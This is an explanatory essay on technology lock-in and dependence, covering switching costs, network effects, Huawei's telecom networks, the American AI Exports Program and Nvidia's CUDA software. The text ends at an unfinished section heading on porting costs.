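# Technology dependence and lock-in through standards, updates and released AI model weights

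## What lock-in is and how it gives a supplier power

Lock-in occurs when a user stays with a technology it would not choose afresh, because the expense and effort of switching outweigh the benefits. For example, a firm may keep an old accounting program long after a better one appears because its staff know the old one and its records are in the old format. Economists began to study lock-in closely in the 1980s, often using typewriter keyboards, railway gauges and video recorders as examples. When the supplier and user are in different countries, lock-in can also give the supplier's government power over the user, because the government can forbid further deliveries and the user cannot easily switch.

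Artificial intelligence (AI) has made dependence on technology suppliers a pressing issue for many governments. A few firms in the United States and China produce the most capable AI models, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and every other country depends on them to some degree. Some of these models stay on the supplier's computers. Others are files that anyone can download, and people disagree about how much independence such a file gives its users. The subject raises three questions: what binds users to a technology, how far a downloadable model frees a rival from its maker, and whether a government can undo a technology's spread by restricting access later.

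### The layers of an AI service

An AI service depends on several layers of technology, called the technology stack. Chips do the arithmetic. Software lets programmers use the chips, and cloud providers rent out large numbers of them in data centres. Trained models run on those machines, and applications such as chatbots or coding assistants let people use the models. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 analysis of American and Chinese strengths, counts eight layers, starting with raw materials and energy and including telecom networks and devices. It argues that the usual American focus on chips, cloud and models overstates American strength and hides the layers where China is strong. A user who becomes independent at one layer can still depend on suppliers at others, as when a company has its own copy of a model but still has to get chips from someone else.

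A developer trains an AI model by running data through it and adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs become useful. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware to load them can run the model without further help from the developer.

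Under hosted access, the weights stay on the supplier's computers and the user sends requests through an app or a programming interface (API). The supplier can improve the model overnight, raise its price or switch it off, as Anthropic did worldwide with its two most advanced models in June 2026 after an American export-control directive. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer often withholds the training data and code. According to Rhodium Group, open-weight models offer advanced capabilities at a fraction of the cost, on infrastructure that the user controls, with access that nobody can revoke. But that access covers only the version already downloaded and gives the user no right to the next one.

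### Switching costs

A switching cost is the one-off cost of moving to another supplier, including rewriting, retraining, testing, lost data and interrupted work. A user leaves when the yearly saving, multiplied by the number of years the user plans ahead, exceeds this cost. Suppose a rival offers an equally good product for 20 a year less than the present supplier charges, and moving costs 60. A user who plans two years ahead would save only 40 and so stays, while one who plans four years ahead would save 80 and so leaves.

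The supplier can make the same calculation. Switching costs 60, so the supplier can charge the two-year user up to 30 a year more than its rival does before that user has a reason to leave. It now charges 20 more, so it could add another 10. For the four-year user the limit is 15 a year, which the supplier already exceeds. The degree of lock-in therefore varies between customers of the same product.

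Lock-in does not necessarily leave buyers worse off, because suppliers compete to acquire customers they can later overcharge. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) set out the simplest model in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field. Two identical firms compete to sell one buyer a unit in each of two periods, and they cannot promise future prices. Suppose each unit costs 100 to make and switching suppliers costs the buyer 60. In the second period, the firm that won the buyer can charge just under 160, because the rival would sell at 100 and the buyer would have to pay another 60 to switch. Both firms foresee that extra 60 and compete for it by cutting the first-period price to 40. The buyer pays 200 in total, which is what the two units cost to make.

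Farrell and Klemperer call the pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs" and give several reasons why it usually works out worse than the simple model implies. Buyers whose demand responds to price buy too much at the low price and too little at the high one. Firms may spend the expected profit on marketing instead of discounts. Newcomers struggle to win enough established customers to reach an efficient size. They judge that, on balance, switching costs seem more likely to raise prices than to lower them. Government involvement adds a further difficulty, because an early discount that can compensate a buyer for high prices later hardly makes up for an export ban that neither party foresaw when they signed.

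Measured switching costs can be large. Among the studies that Farrell and Klemperer collect, one estimated the cost of changing breakfast cereals at $3.43 per household, more than the price of any brand in the data. Another estimated the cost of moving a Norwegian bank loan at 4.12% of the loan. A study of computer purchases by American federal agencies in the 1970s found that agencies tended to buy again from their existing vendor, even after the researcher controlled for other reasons that vendor might suit the agency. These estimates are rough because the studies assume that customers ignore what today's choice will cost them later.

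Switching costs also differ in kind. A user who has learned two systems can move between them without further training, but a user who rents equipment must pay to return it at every switch. Some costs come from contracts, such as loyalty discounts, and end with the contract. For software, the largest switching cost is often porting, which means changing a program so that it runs on different hardware or another platform. Programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, are an example. Regulators can lower some of these costs. When American rules let firms take their toll-free telephone numbers to a new carrier, the largest carrier cut its prices substantially, according to a study that Farrell and Klemperer cite.

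### Network effects

Even a user with no switching costs may find it hard to leave a technology that has network effects, which means it becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro developed the theory of network effects in the 1980s. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects with have the same gauge.

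Many network effects work through a third party. Programmers write first for Microsoft's Windows because it has the most users, and users choose Windows because it has the most programs. A slightly better rival would have to win over programmers, computer makers and customers at about the same time. Porting programs to the rival system weakens the effect, since a program that runs on both systems no longer ties its users to either. A shared standard, a specification that lets products from different makers work together, weakens it further. Farrell and Klemperer recount that in the early American telephone industry, the dominant Bell company refused to connect its lines to those of independent local firms. Some customers paid for both services, although one subscription would have reached everybody if the networks had been connected.

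The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how network effects can make a chance outcome permanent. He worked out a model in the paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In a small version of the model, users arrive one at a time in random order and choose technology A or technology B for good. Half prefer A by 2 points, and half prefer B by 2. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value for the next user, whatever that user's taste.

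| A's lead over B, in adopters | Next user, if a natural A user | Next user, if a natural B user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A better by 2 | B better by 2 |
| 2 | A better by 4 | Tie |
| 3 | A better by 5 | A better by 1 |
| 100 | A better by 102 | A better by 98 |

While the lead is small, users follow their own taste, so the lead rises and falls at random. Once A leads by more than 2, even natural B users pick A, so every new arrival widens the gap and B never recovers. The same happens in reverse if B leads by more than 2. With these numbers, there is a one in four chance that the first three arrivals share a taste and settle the outcome. On average, it takes nine arrivals. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one.

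The model also explains why late intervention often disappoints. Bringing natural B users back to B would take a subsidy of a little more than 1 point at a lead of 3, but more than 98 points at a lead of 100. Arthur concluded that small subsidies will not re-establish an excluded technology, while large ones can swing the whole market and drive out the leader.

Arthur's result, though, depends on the assumption that nobody owns either technology, so no firm can cut its price to win early users. He also assumes that users cannot wait, that they ignore what later arrivals will do, and that each extra adopter keeps adding benefit, however many there already are. Arthur noted that if this benefit levels off, both technologies can survive side by side.

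### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to stop the type bars from clashing. The arms maker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs with no type bars to clash were appearing. Touch typing came next, and its inventors designed it for Remington's keyboard from the start.

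David identified three causes. First, a machine was worth more to an employer when many typists knew its layout, and a layout was worth more to a typist when many machines used it. Second, each new QWERTY user therefore made the system cheaper for the next. Third, retraining typists was expensive but rearranging keys was cheap, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David thought it had standardised on "the wrong system", and he cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the alternative Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

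Two other economists, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), disputed the facts in *The Fable of the Keys*. They reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the record of competition among early keyboards, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. If they are right, typists have stayed with QWERTY because they have little to gain by switching.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three situations that accounts of lock-in tend to confuse. In the first, chance picks one of several equally good options, which harms nobody. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know and regret it when they learn more. In the third, people stay with a worse option even though a known, feasible alternative would be better after counting the cost of switching. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third, an avoidable error,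 gives a government something to correct, and they consider it rare.

Arthur's payoff table shows why. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B becomes the better choice if more than thirty people adopt it. If users know this and expect a large market, they all choose B from the start, and if nobody knows it, nobody has made an avoidable mistake. Harmful lock-in therefore requires someone who knows that B is better but does not profit from knowing it, as they might by buying the rights to B and subsidising its first users. In a variant where each payoff depends only on earlier adopters and 100 users will choose, Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the owner of B could afford up to 2,090 in subsidies and the owner of A up to 1,450.

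Their counterexample is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format that recorded for four hours, twice as long as Betamax then could, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found similar evidence in experimental markets in 2009. According to the blog post Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), they found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. A laboratory can hardly reproduce decades of training and installed equipment, so the result is better evidence about whether people can coordinate than about how hard and expensive it is for them to switch.

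Farrell and Klemperer take a middle position. They observe that even new typists, who have no old habits to unlearn, choose QWERTY. If typing fills a fifth of a typist's working time and QWERTY is 5% slower, compatibility with everyone else must be worth at least 1% of earnings to that typist. This inference holds only if QWERTY is slower, which is disputed. Farrell and Klemperer accept that the case studies do not settle whether markets choose efficiently.

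Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger argument about keyboards, and they reasonably ask for proof that a feasible improvement exists. But a supplier can have power over its users even when the market has chosen the best technology. That technology can still be hard to leave, and users can still suffer if the supplier stops providing it.

### From firms to states

A commercial supplier who holds customers in this way mostly wants a higher price. A government may want something else, such as to change another country's policy or slow down a rival. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed that kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His main case was Germany in the 1930s. According to an essay in American Affairs, Germany deliberately sought trade with smaller and less industrialised countries that it could "entangle" in its own economy. A country that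 sells much of its harvest to one buyer cannot quickly find another, so the buyer gains influence from being able to stop the trade, even if it never does. Germany paid some of its eastern European partners more than world prices, but Hirschman denied that this was necessary to gain influence. A supplier has the same kind of power when its customers have no alternative.

In a cut-off, the user loses the technology and the supplier loses the sales, so power depends on who loses less. Suppose the user would lose 50 and the supplier 5. The user would concede anything worth less than 50 to avoid the cut-off, and the supplier risks little by threatening it. Now suppose the user arranges a second source, which cuts its loss to 10, while the supplier comes to rely on the user's market and would lose 30. The same threat then gives the supplier very little power. The comparison is harder when a government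 orders the cut-off and a private firm loses the revenue, because the party that decides is not the one that bears most of the loss.

Countries can prepare by using trade to stockpile materials and by shifting their purchases toward reliable partners, which Hirschman called the "supply effect". A column on interest.co.nz cites the stockpiling of rare earths and the drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors as current examples.

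Hirschman dealt mostly with pairs of countries. In modern networks, traffic between two members may pass through a third, which gives the third a source of power that trade figures between two countries do not capture. Farrell and Newman (2019) examined this power in *Weaponized interdependence* (this Farrell is the political scientist Henry Farrell, not the economist Joseph Farrell). Global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny an adversary access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). They tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the gain as a bargaining advantage that an actor's position in the network gives it over the others inside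 it.

Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exert power through a hub only if it possesses the hub, has jurisdiction over the firms that run it, and has domestic institutions able to give those firms orders. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, appears to meet these conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and the June 2026 directive showed that the American government has the legal means to restrict access. But a chokepoint works only while others have no way around it, and each use gives them a reason to develop an alternative.

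### What a user keeps and what stops arriving

When a supplier cuts off a user, the harm depends on what the user keeps. The user keeps files, skills, data and installed equipment, but stops receiving updates, repairs, spare parts and new versions. Technologies differ widely in how much the user keeps and how much stops.

| Technology | What the user keeps | What stops arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Installed equipment | The machines and the skill to run them | Spare parts, repairs, replacements |
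| Software on the user's own computers | The installed version | Security fixes, new features, support |
| Hosted AI model | Its own data, prompts and skills | The model itself, at once |
| Downloaded model weights | The model, as it stood on release | Later versions from the developer |

Some things that a user keeps lose value faster than others. A radio mast may work for years without its maker's support. A computer program that gets no security fixes becomes dangerous sooner, and an AI model falls behind as competitors' models improve, although its own weights do not change. A user with the people and hardware to do the supplier's work may slow the decline by repairing machines, patching code or training a downloaded model further, which is known as fine-tuning.

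A user who is cut off loses at most the difference in value between the withdrawn technology and the best substitute, plus the cost of switching. This is an upper limit because the user can always switch, and will do something else only if that means a smaller loss. The difference in value must include the improvements the old supplier would have provided, and the cost of switching must include work lost in the meantime, which is greater when the cut-off comes without warning.

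Suppose a technology is worth 100 a year to a user, a substitute is worth 85, and moving to the substitute costs 20. A user who moves at once loses 15 a year plus the 20, or 65 over three years. Now suppose the user has kept a working copy that, without updates, is worth 90 in the first year, 70 in the second and 50 in the third. If the user never moves, it loses 10, 30 and 50, or 90 in total. If it uses the copy for one year and then moves, it loses 10 in the first year, 20 for the move and 15 in each of the remaining two years, or 60 in total. Keeping the copy saves only 5 compared with moving at once, but it also gives the user a year to prepare.

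The rule separates lock-in from technology dependence, which can look the same from outside. The two-year user who stayed with a supplier charging 20 a year too much was locked in, but a cut-off would cost it only 20, because it would pay 60 to move and save 40 afterwards. Its supplier could overcharge it but could not do it great harm. A user whose best substitute is far worse is in a much weaker position, even if moving costs nothing. Technology dependence means this exposure to harm. The substitute also has to be one the user can get. If it comes from a firm under the same government's authority as the current supplier, or in quantities too small to meet demand, the user must measure the gap to the next best substitute.

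## Huawei's telecom networks: standards, finance and the cost of removal

American officials often point to mobile phone networks when they warn about dependence on Chinese AI. The Chinese company Huawei is the world's largest maker of the equipment these networks run on, including base stations and routers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) attributes much of that position to Chinese state credit, which let operators in poorer countries buy equipment they could not otherwise afford. A Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the prices.

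The United States feared that China might use Huawei's equipment to spy, or to shut networks down in a war. According to Sharma, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state espionage through a hidden backdoor in the equipment. The evidence that operators find it hard to leave Huawei is much stronger.

### What binds an operator to its equipment

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network consists of the radios on each mast and the computers, called baseband units, that process their signals. The core network identifies subscribers, connects their calls and routes their data. Radio equipment can last about ten years, and an operator that removes it early loses the remaining years of use. If a radio costs 100 and lasts ten years, removing it after three years wastes about 70, and removing it after eight wastes about 20.

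Equipment from successive generations also has to work together. In most early 5G networks, a phone connects first to a 4G base station, which then adds a 5G connection for speed. The two base stations have to coordinate constantly, and operators found this easiest when both came from the same maker. An operator with Huawei 4G equipment that wanted 5G from Huawei's European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, often had to replace the 4G equipment as well. If Huawei charges 100 for new 5G equipment, and replacing 4G equipment that still has years of use left costs 80, a rival can win the order on price only by charging less than 20 for its 5G equipment.

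Maintenance contracts and training make it more expensive for an operator to switch equipment makers. The maker supplies software fixes and spare parts, and sometimes the engineers who run the network day to day. The operator's own staff learn that maker's management software and have to retrain if the operator switches.

An operator that bought its network on supplier credit may find that, while it is still repaying the loan, only a bank that backs the original supplier will lend it the money for another network. In principle, the debt itself should not affect the decision to switch, because the operator owes the money whether or not it keeps the equipment. Botting (2025) argues in *America's AI Export Strategy* that subsidies and strategic financing of this kind entrenched Huawei's equipment across Africa, Europe and Asia.

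### How companies agree on a 5G standard

Because all 5G networks follow the same standard, a phone bought in one country works in another. Companies write the standard in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which brings together seven regional standards bodies from Europe, North America and Asia. The work proceeds in steps:

1. Companies propose a topic, and a working group studies whether a solution is feasible.
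2. If at least four member companies support the work, a higher-level group can approve it as a formal project with a schedule.
3. Engineers from the member companies submit competing technical proposals, test them in simulations and negotiate a common text.
4. The group decides by consensus. If that fails, it can vote, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast.
5. The project freezes the finished set of specifications, called a release, and afterwards accepts only corrections. The regional bodies then publish the release as their own standards.

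The first release of the 5G standard appeared in stages in 2017 and 2018. While it was being developed, companies disagreed about which error-correcting codes should let a receiver repair a damaged signal. Huawei backed polar codes, while Qualcomm, an American chip designer, and others backed a method called LDPC. In November 2016 the working group chose LDPC for users' data and polar codes for the control signals that manage the connection, so Huawei had to build its rivals' preferred method into its equipment as well as its own.

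Many of the methods in a standard are patented. A patent is standard-essential if a manufacturer cannot follow the standard without using the invention it covers. Companies that take part in 3GPP declare the patents they think may be essential and promise to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The European standards body ETSI keeps the main register of these declarations but does not check whether each patent is essential. Huawei leads the count of declared 5G patents, as Sharma notes, with about 15% of patent families in a 2021 tally by the data firm IPlytics. A company can raise its share of this count by declaring patents that may not be essential.

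The patents bring Huawei money. In 2021 it announced a maximum royalty of $2.50 for each 5G phone, or half a percent of the price of a $500 phone. Phone makers owe royalties even if they buy nothing from Huawei, so a country that removes every Huawei base station will still contribute to its income. If a maker refuses to take a licence, the patent owner can ask a court to stop sales of the product. Huawei lost such a case in the British Supreme Court in 2020 over another company's patents. But the maker can end the ban by taking a licence on the court's terms, and the patent gives its owner no technical means of turning off a network. Huawei's patents also did not protect its own phones from losing access to Google's services in 2019.

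Influence over future standards is harder to measure. According to Rhodium Group, China usually develops a technology at home, shows that it works, and uses that success to shape global standards in favour of Chinese firms. Huawei's size also gave it the standing to propose a new internet architecture at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms. The agency did not adopt the proposal, which suggests that a large supplier can get a proposal considered more easily than it can get it adopted.

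### Open and proprietary interfaces

A standard lowers switching costs only at the connections it covers. The 5G standard specifies the link between phone and mast in detail, so subscribers can change phones freely. Manufacturers had much more freedom over the link between a radio and its baseband unit, and each designed it differently. An operator that wanted a new maker's baseband units usually had to buy that maker's radios too.

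In 2018 a group of operators founded the O-RAN Alliance to write open specifications for the link between radios and baseband units, and for other links inside the radio network. Suppose the radios at a site cost 60 and the baseband unit costs 40. With a proprietary link, switching to another maker's baseband unit costs 100, because the operator must replace the radios too. With an open link it costs 40, plus the work of making two companies' products run together, which can be considerable. When something fails, each supplier may blame the other.

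Open interfaces also do not guarantee that an operator will use several suppliers. When the American operator AT&T announced its move to open radio equipment in 2023, it gave most of the work to Ericsson in a deal worth up to about $14 billion. AT&T's next change of supplier should be cheaper, but for now the company depends heavily on Ericsson. The new specifications did little for operators that already had Huawei's older equipment, because open interfaces make a supplier easier to replace only if the installed equipment already has them.

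### Ethiopia's two Chinese suppliers

Sharma describes how this kind of dependence looks to Ethiopia, a buyer with few alternatives. In 2006 ZTE, a state-controlled Chinese company and Huawei's main domestic rival, offered the country $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national telecom network. No Western lender would match this, and the Chinese credit did not require Ethiopia to liberalise its economy. The government accepted, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years.

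The terms also had drawbacks for Ethiopia, which awarded very large contracts without competitive bidding and took on repayments that stretched over a decade. Once the network was running, ZTE had an advantage over rivals, whose equipment would have to work with ZTE's or replace it. Ethiopia eventually split the follow-on work between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power, signing a contract worth about $800 million with each in 2013.

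Having two suppliers helps even if the buyer never removes either. Both know the network and have trained staff in the country, so the buyer can switch its next order between them at a modest cost. This limits how much either can raise its price. But both of Ethiopia's suppliers were Chinese and relied on Chinese state finance, so splitting the work between them reduced each company's power over Ethiopia without much reducing the Chinese government's. Sharma reports no threat by Beijing to cut off the network, and describes the harm as weaker bargaining over price and terms. Ethiopia also got a network years before it might otherwise have had one, so accepting the dependence may well have been sensible.

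### Removing the equipment

The United States had relatively little Huawei equipment to remove. Its largest carriers had mostly avoided the company, but small rural carriers had bought its equipment because it was cheap. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which became law in 2020, required the Federal Communications Commission to list equipment that threatened national security and to pay small carriers to replace it, a programme known in the industry as "rip and replace". At first the programme covered carriers with up to 2 million customers, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress later widened it. Congress also provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, nearly all of it for these payments.

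Sharma puts the approved costs at $4.98 billion, but in 2022 the FCC could give carriers only 39.5% of their approved amounts. The shortfall lasted until December 2024, when a new law let the agency borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, as the Benton Institute's *FCC Anounces Additional Congressional Funding* reports. Together, the earlier funding and the new borrowing match the full $4.98 billion. The FCC has since repaid the loan from a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies, which raised $3.572 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*.

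The law gives each carrier one year from its first payment to finish the work. Most had a deadline of 8 May 2026 after earlier extensions, the FCC told Congress that June. By then carriers had completed 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Most of the others received more time, and the FCC required further progress reports from them in September. The jump from 13 to 53 after full funding arrived suggests that money had been a serious obstacle, but most projects were still unfinished after a year of full funding. The projects cost an average of about $40 million each, and they remove only two suppliers from a small part of the American market.

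Britain had far more at stake, because BT and Vodafone, two of its largest operators, used Huawei widely. In July 2020 the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of that year and told operators to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It also set an earlier deadline of January 2023 for core networks, which it extended in 2022 to December 2023. Before the decision, BT's technology chief, Howard Watson, had told a parliamentary committee that removal within three years would black out customers' service, and asked for at least five years and preferably seven. Oliver Dowden, the minister in charge, estimated that the government's restrictions on Huawei would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

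The British timetable let operators replace much of the equipment near the end of its working life, which reduced waste. Britain could also leave the cost to the operators, whereas many small American carriers could not have paid. But waiting leaves the equipment, and whatever risk it carries, in place for seven years.

Britain's decision also shows that a buyer can depend on a government that had no part in the sale. In January 2020 ministers allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of 5G networks. In May the United States stopped Huawei from getting chips made with American technology. Britain's cybersecurity agency concluded that it could no longer vouch for equipment that Huawei would have to redesign around other chips, and the July ban followed.

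### The American AI Exports Program

In CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington research institute, the White House's director of science and technology policy described trying to persuade other countries' technology ministers to replace Huawei during the first Trump administration. They refused even when they could get Western equipment that Kratsios considered better. He blamed the refusals on the lack of a complete package with attractive finance. He argued that the United States has its own AI products to offer at every layer, and should make them as easy to buy as Huawei's networks.

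The result is the American AI Exports Program, which an executive order created in July 2025. The terms appear in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A group of companies, led by an American one, must offer five layers together: computing hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. The main conditions concern who makes them:

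- American content should make up at least 51% of the value of the hardware, though the government can make exceptions.
- American owners must normally hold at least 51% of the company that owns the AI model. An allied country's open-weight model can qualify if an American-controlled company deploys and supports it.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a category that includes China, and Chinese open-weight models are excluded.
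- A foreign company can be the lead supplier of hardware or models only in its home country, and only with special approval.

GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) points out that the last condition would, for example, let the French developer Mistral supply the models in a package for France. In return, the American government promotes approved packages abroad, speeds up its review of their export licences and refers buyers to federal lenders, but it does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer.

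The government received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November 2026 it approved 33 groups and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "super intelligence". IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counts 19 lead companies among them, including Microsoft and IBM, and stresses that approval is not an export contract. A second phase opened on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) explains that these companies do not have to offer every layer. This makes the programme more useful to countries that want American chips but not American models.

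The largest agreement signed that month was with Qatar, on 23 November. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028. Qatar's national AI company will get 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run there. American companies would therefore still control two thirds of the chips after they reach Qatar. The announcement presents this as a deal between governments and does not link it to the 33 packages.

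### Whether buyers will accept the dependence

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could become a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. American AI companies already sell widely abroad, and a government that promotes a sale can take credit for it even if its help made no difference. Kratsios answers that this overlooks the buyers he has in mind, who lack a large company's experience in choosing chips, cloud and models separately.

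A more basic objection is that many governments want to avoid buying a complete package. GPPi, a Berlin policy institute, suggests that the US government could make access to its most restricted technology conditional on buying American products at the other layers too. The buyer would be in Ethiopia's position after 2013, with several suppliers all backed by the same government. If that government stopped exports, the buyer would keep its chips but could lose any models and cloud services run from abroad.

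The United Arab Emirates shows how a rich buyer can limit its dependence on any one supplier country. New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* describes how G42, an Emirati technology company, sold its Chinese holdings to secure a partnership that brings in American chips and models. Meanwhile, a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi built its K2 Think model on a Chinese open-weight model, and the country kept its Huawei 5G network. The institute concludes that countries will not necessarily choose one side or accept its whole package. But it acknowledges that few others have the Emirates' money, and a poorer country may have to take whichever package comes with a loan.

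CSIS's *An "America First" Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* recommends including allied companies across the whole stack. This could make the offer more attractive and would give buyers a little protection if the allied supplier's government disagreed with Washington. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejects the worry about dependence and calls digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", as Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports. He has a point, since a country that insists on its own technology may get something worse. But his argument depends on buyers trusting that American supply will continue, and the export order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 damaged that trust. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that he expected the order to push much of the world further toward Chinese open-weight models.

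Three days after the 33 approvals, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a rule that requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that the chips will be diverted. GPPi expects the exports programme to compete hardest with China in markets that include Brazil and Indonesia. The rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Brazil without a licence, but a Brazilian company that wants to own the same chips needs the US government's approval.

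## Nvidia's CUDA software and the sale of chips to China

AI developers depend on Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, as much for its software as for its chips, whereas mobile operators depend on Huawei mainly for the equipment on their masts. Since 2007 Nvidia has supplied CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that it builds only for its own chips. Programmers learned CUDA, universities taught it, and much AI software is now written for it.

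Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the United States should sell chips to China so that Chinese developers keep building on American technology. Opponents expect China to replace Nvidia as soon as it can, and they worry about what it will do with the chips in the meantime. American policy has swung between these views since 2022.

### One multiplication, from PyTorch to the chip

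Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free library for the Python language. Suppose a program multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The programmer types `y = x @ w`, and the chip has to do about 137 billion additions and multiplications. The command reaches the chip in five steps:

1. PyTorch checks which device holds the matrices and what number format they use, and picks the matching routine.
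2. That routine calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. The library contains many versions of the multiplication and selects one that should be fast for these sizes on this chip.
3. Each version is a kernel, a small program that thousands of threads on the chip run at the same time. Nvidia has usually compiled it in advance, which means translating it into the chip's own instructions.
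4. The CUDA driver places the kernel in the chip's queue.
5. The chip divides the answer into tiles, for example 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, and shares them among its processors. Each processor copies the data it needs into fast local memory, multiplies, and writes the result back.

Nvidia's H200, a previous-generation chip, would need at least 0.14 milliseconds for this. How close it gets to that minimum depends largely on the kernel, which has to fetch the next block of data while the chip is still working on the current one. Engineers tune kernels to the memory sizes and timing of one chip, so a kernel that runs very well on that chip can be slow on another.

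CUDA's age also helps keep developers on it. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that when a program on CUDA fails, the fault is more likely in the developer's own code than in CUDA's.

### Moving to AMD or Huawei

Nvidia's American rival AMD offers a similar set of software called ROCm. Huawei's set, for its Ascend AI chips, is called CANN.

| Part of the software | Nvidia | AMD | Huawei Ascend |
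|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's PyTorch script | Runs as written | Usually runs as written | Needs a Huawei plug-in and small edits |
| Matrix library | cuBLAS | rocBLAS | CANN's operator library |
| Language for custom kernels | CUDA C++ | HIP, closely modelled on CUDA | Ascend C, a different design |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | RCCL | HCCL |

A developer who uses only standard operations can leave most of the work of switching chips to the chipmaker. Custom kernels, which advanced developers write to speed up the operations their models use most, take the most work to move. AMD supplies a tool that translates CUDA kernel source code into HIP, often by little more than changing names, but the result may still need tuning. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data-centre chips in groups of 64, so a kernel that assumes 32 can run slowly or give wrong answers on AMD's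 chips.

Moving to Ascend takes more rewriting because Ascend chips have separate units for matrix arithmetic and for everything else, and the programmer has to plan how data moves between them. Nvidia's licence also forbids reverse-engineering compiled CUDA programs to run them on rival chips, which rules out one shortcut for developers who don't have the source code.

Running a finished model, called inference, is easier to move to new hardware than training, because it needs only the forward calculation from input to output. The developer can spread requests over separate small groups of chips and compare the answers with those from the old hardware. Training also needs a backward calculation that works out how to adjust each weight, so many kernels need a second version. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step, and one faulty chip can stop them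 all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Rounding errors that are harmless in a single answer can also accumulate over weeks of training.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek had gone back to Nvidia chips for training and was using Ascend for inference. Huawei had better results with its own chips. In May 2025 its researchers reported training a model with 718 billion weights on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30% of the chips' theoretical speed. Meta had reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, which it trained on Nvidia chips. The two models differ in design, so the chips may not explain the whole gap.

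### What porting costs, and whether AI makes it cheaper

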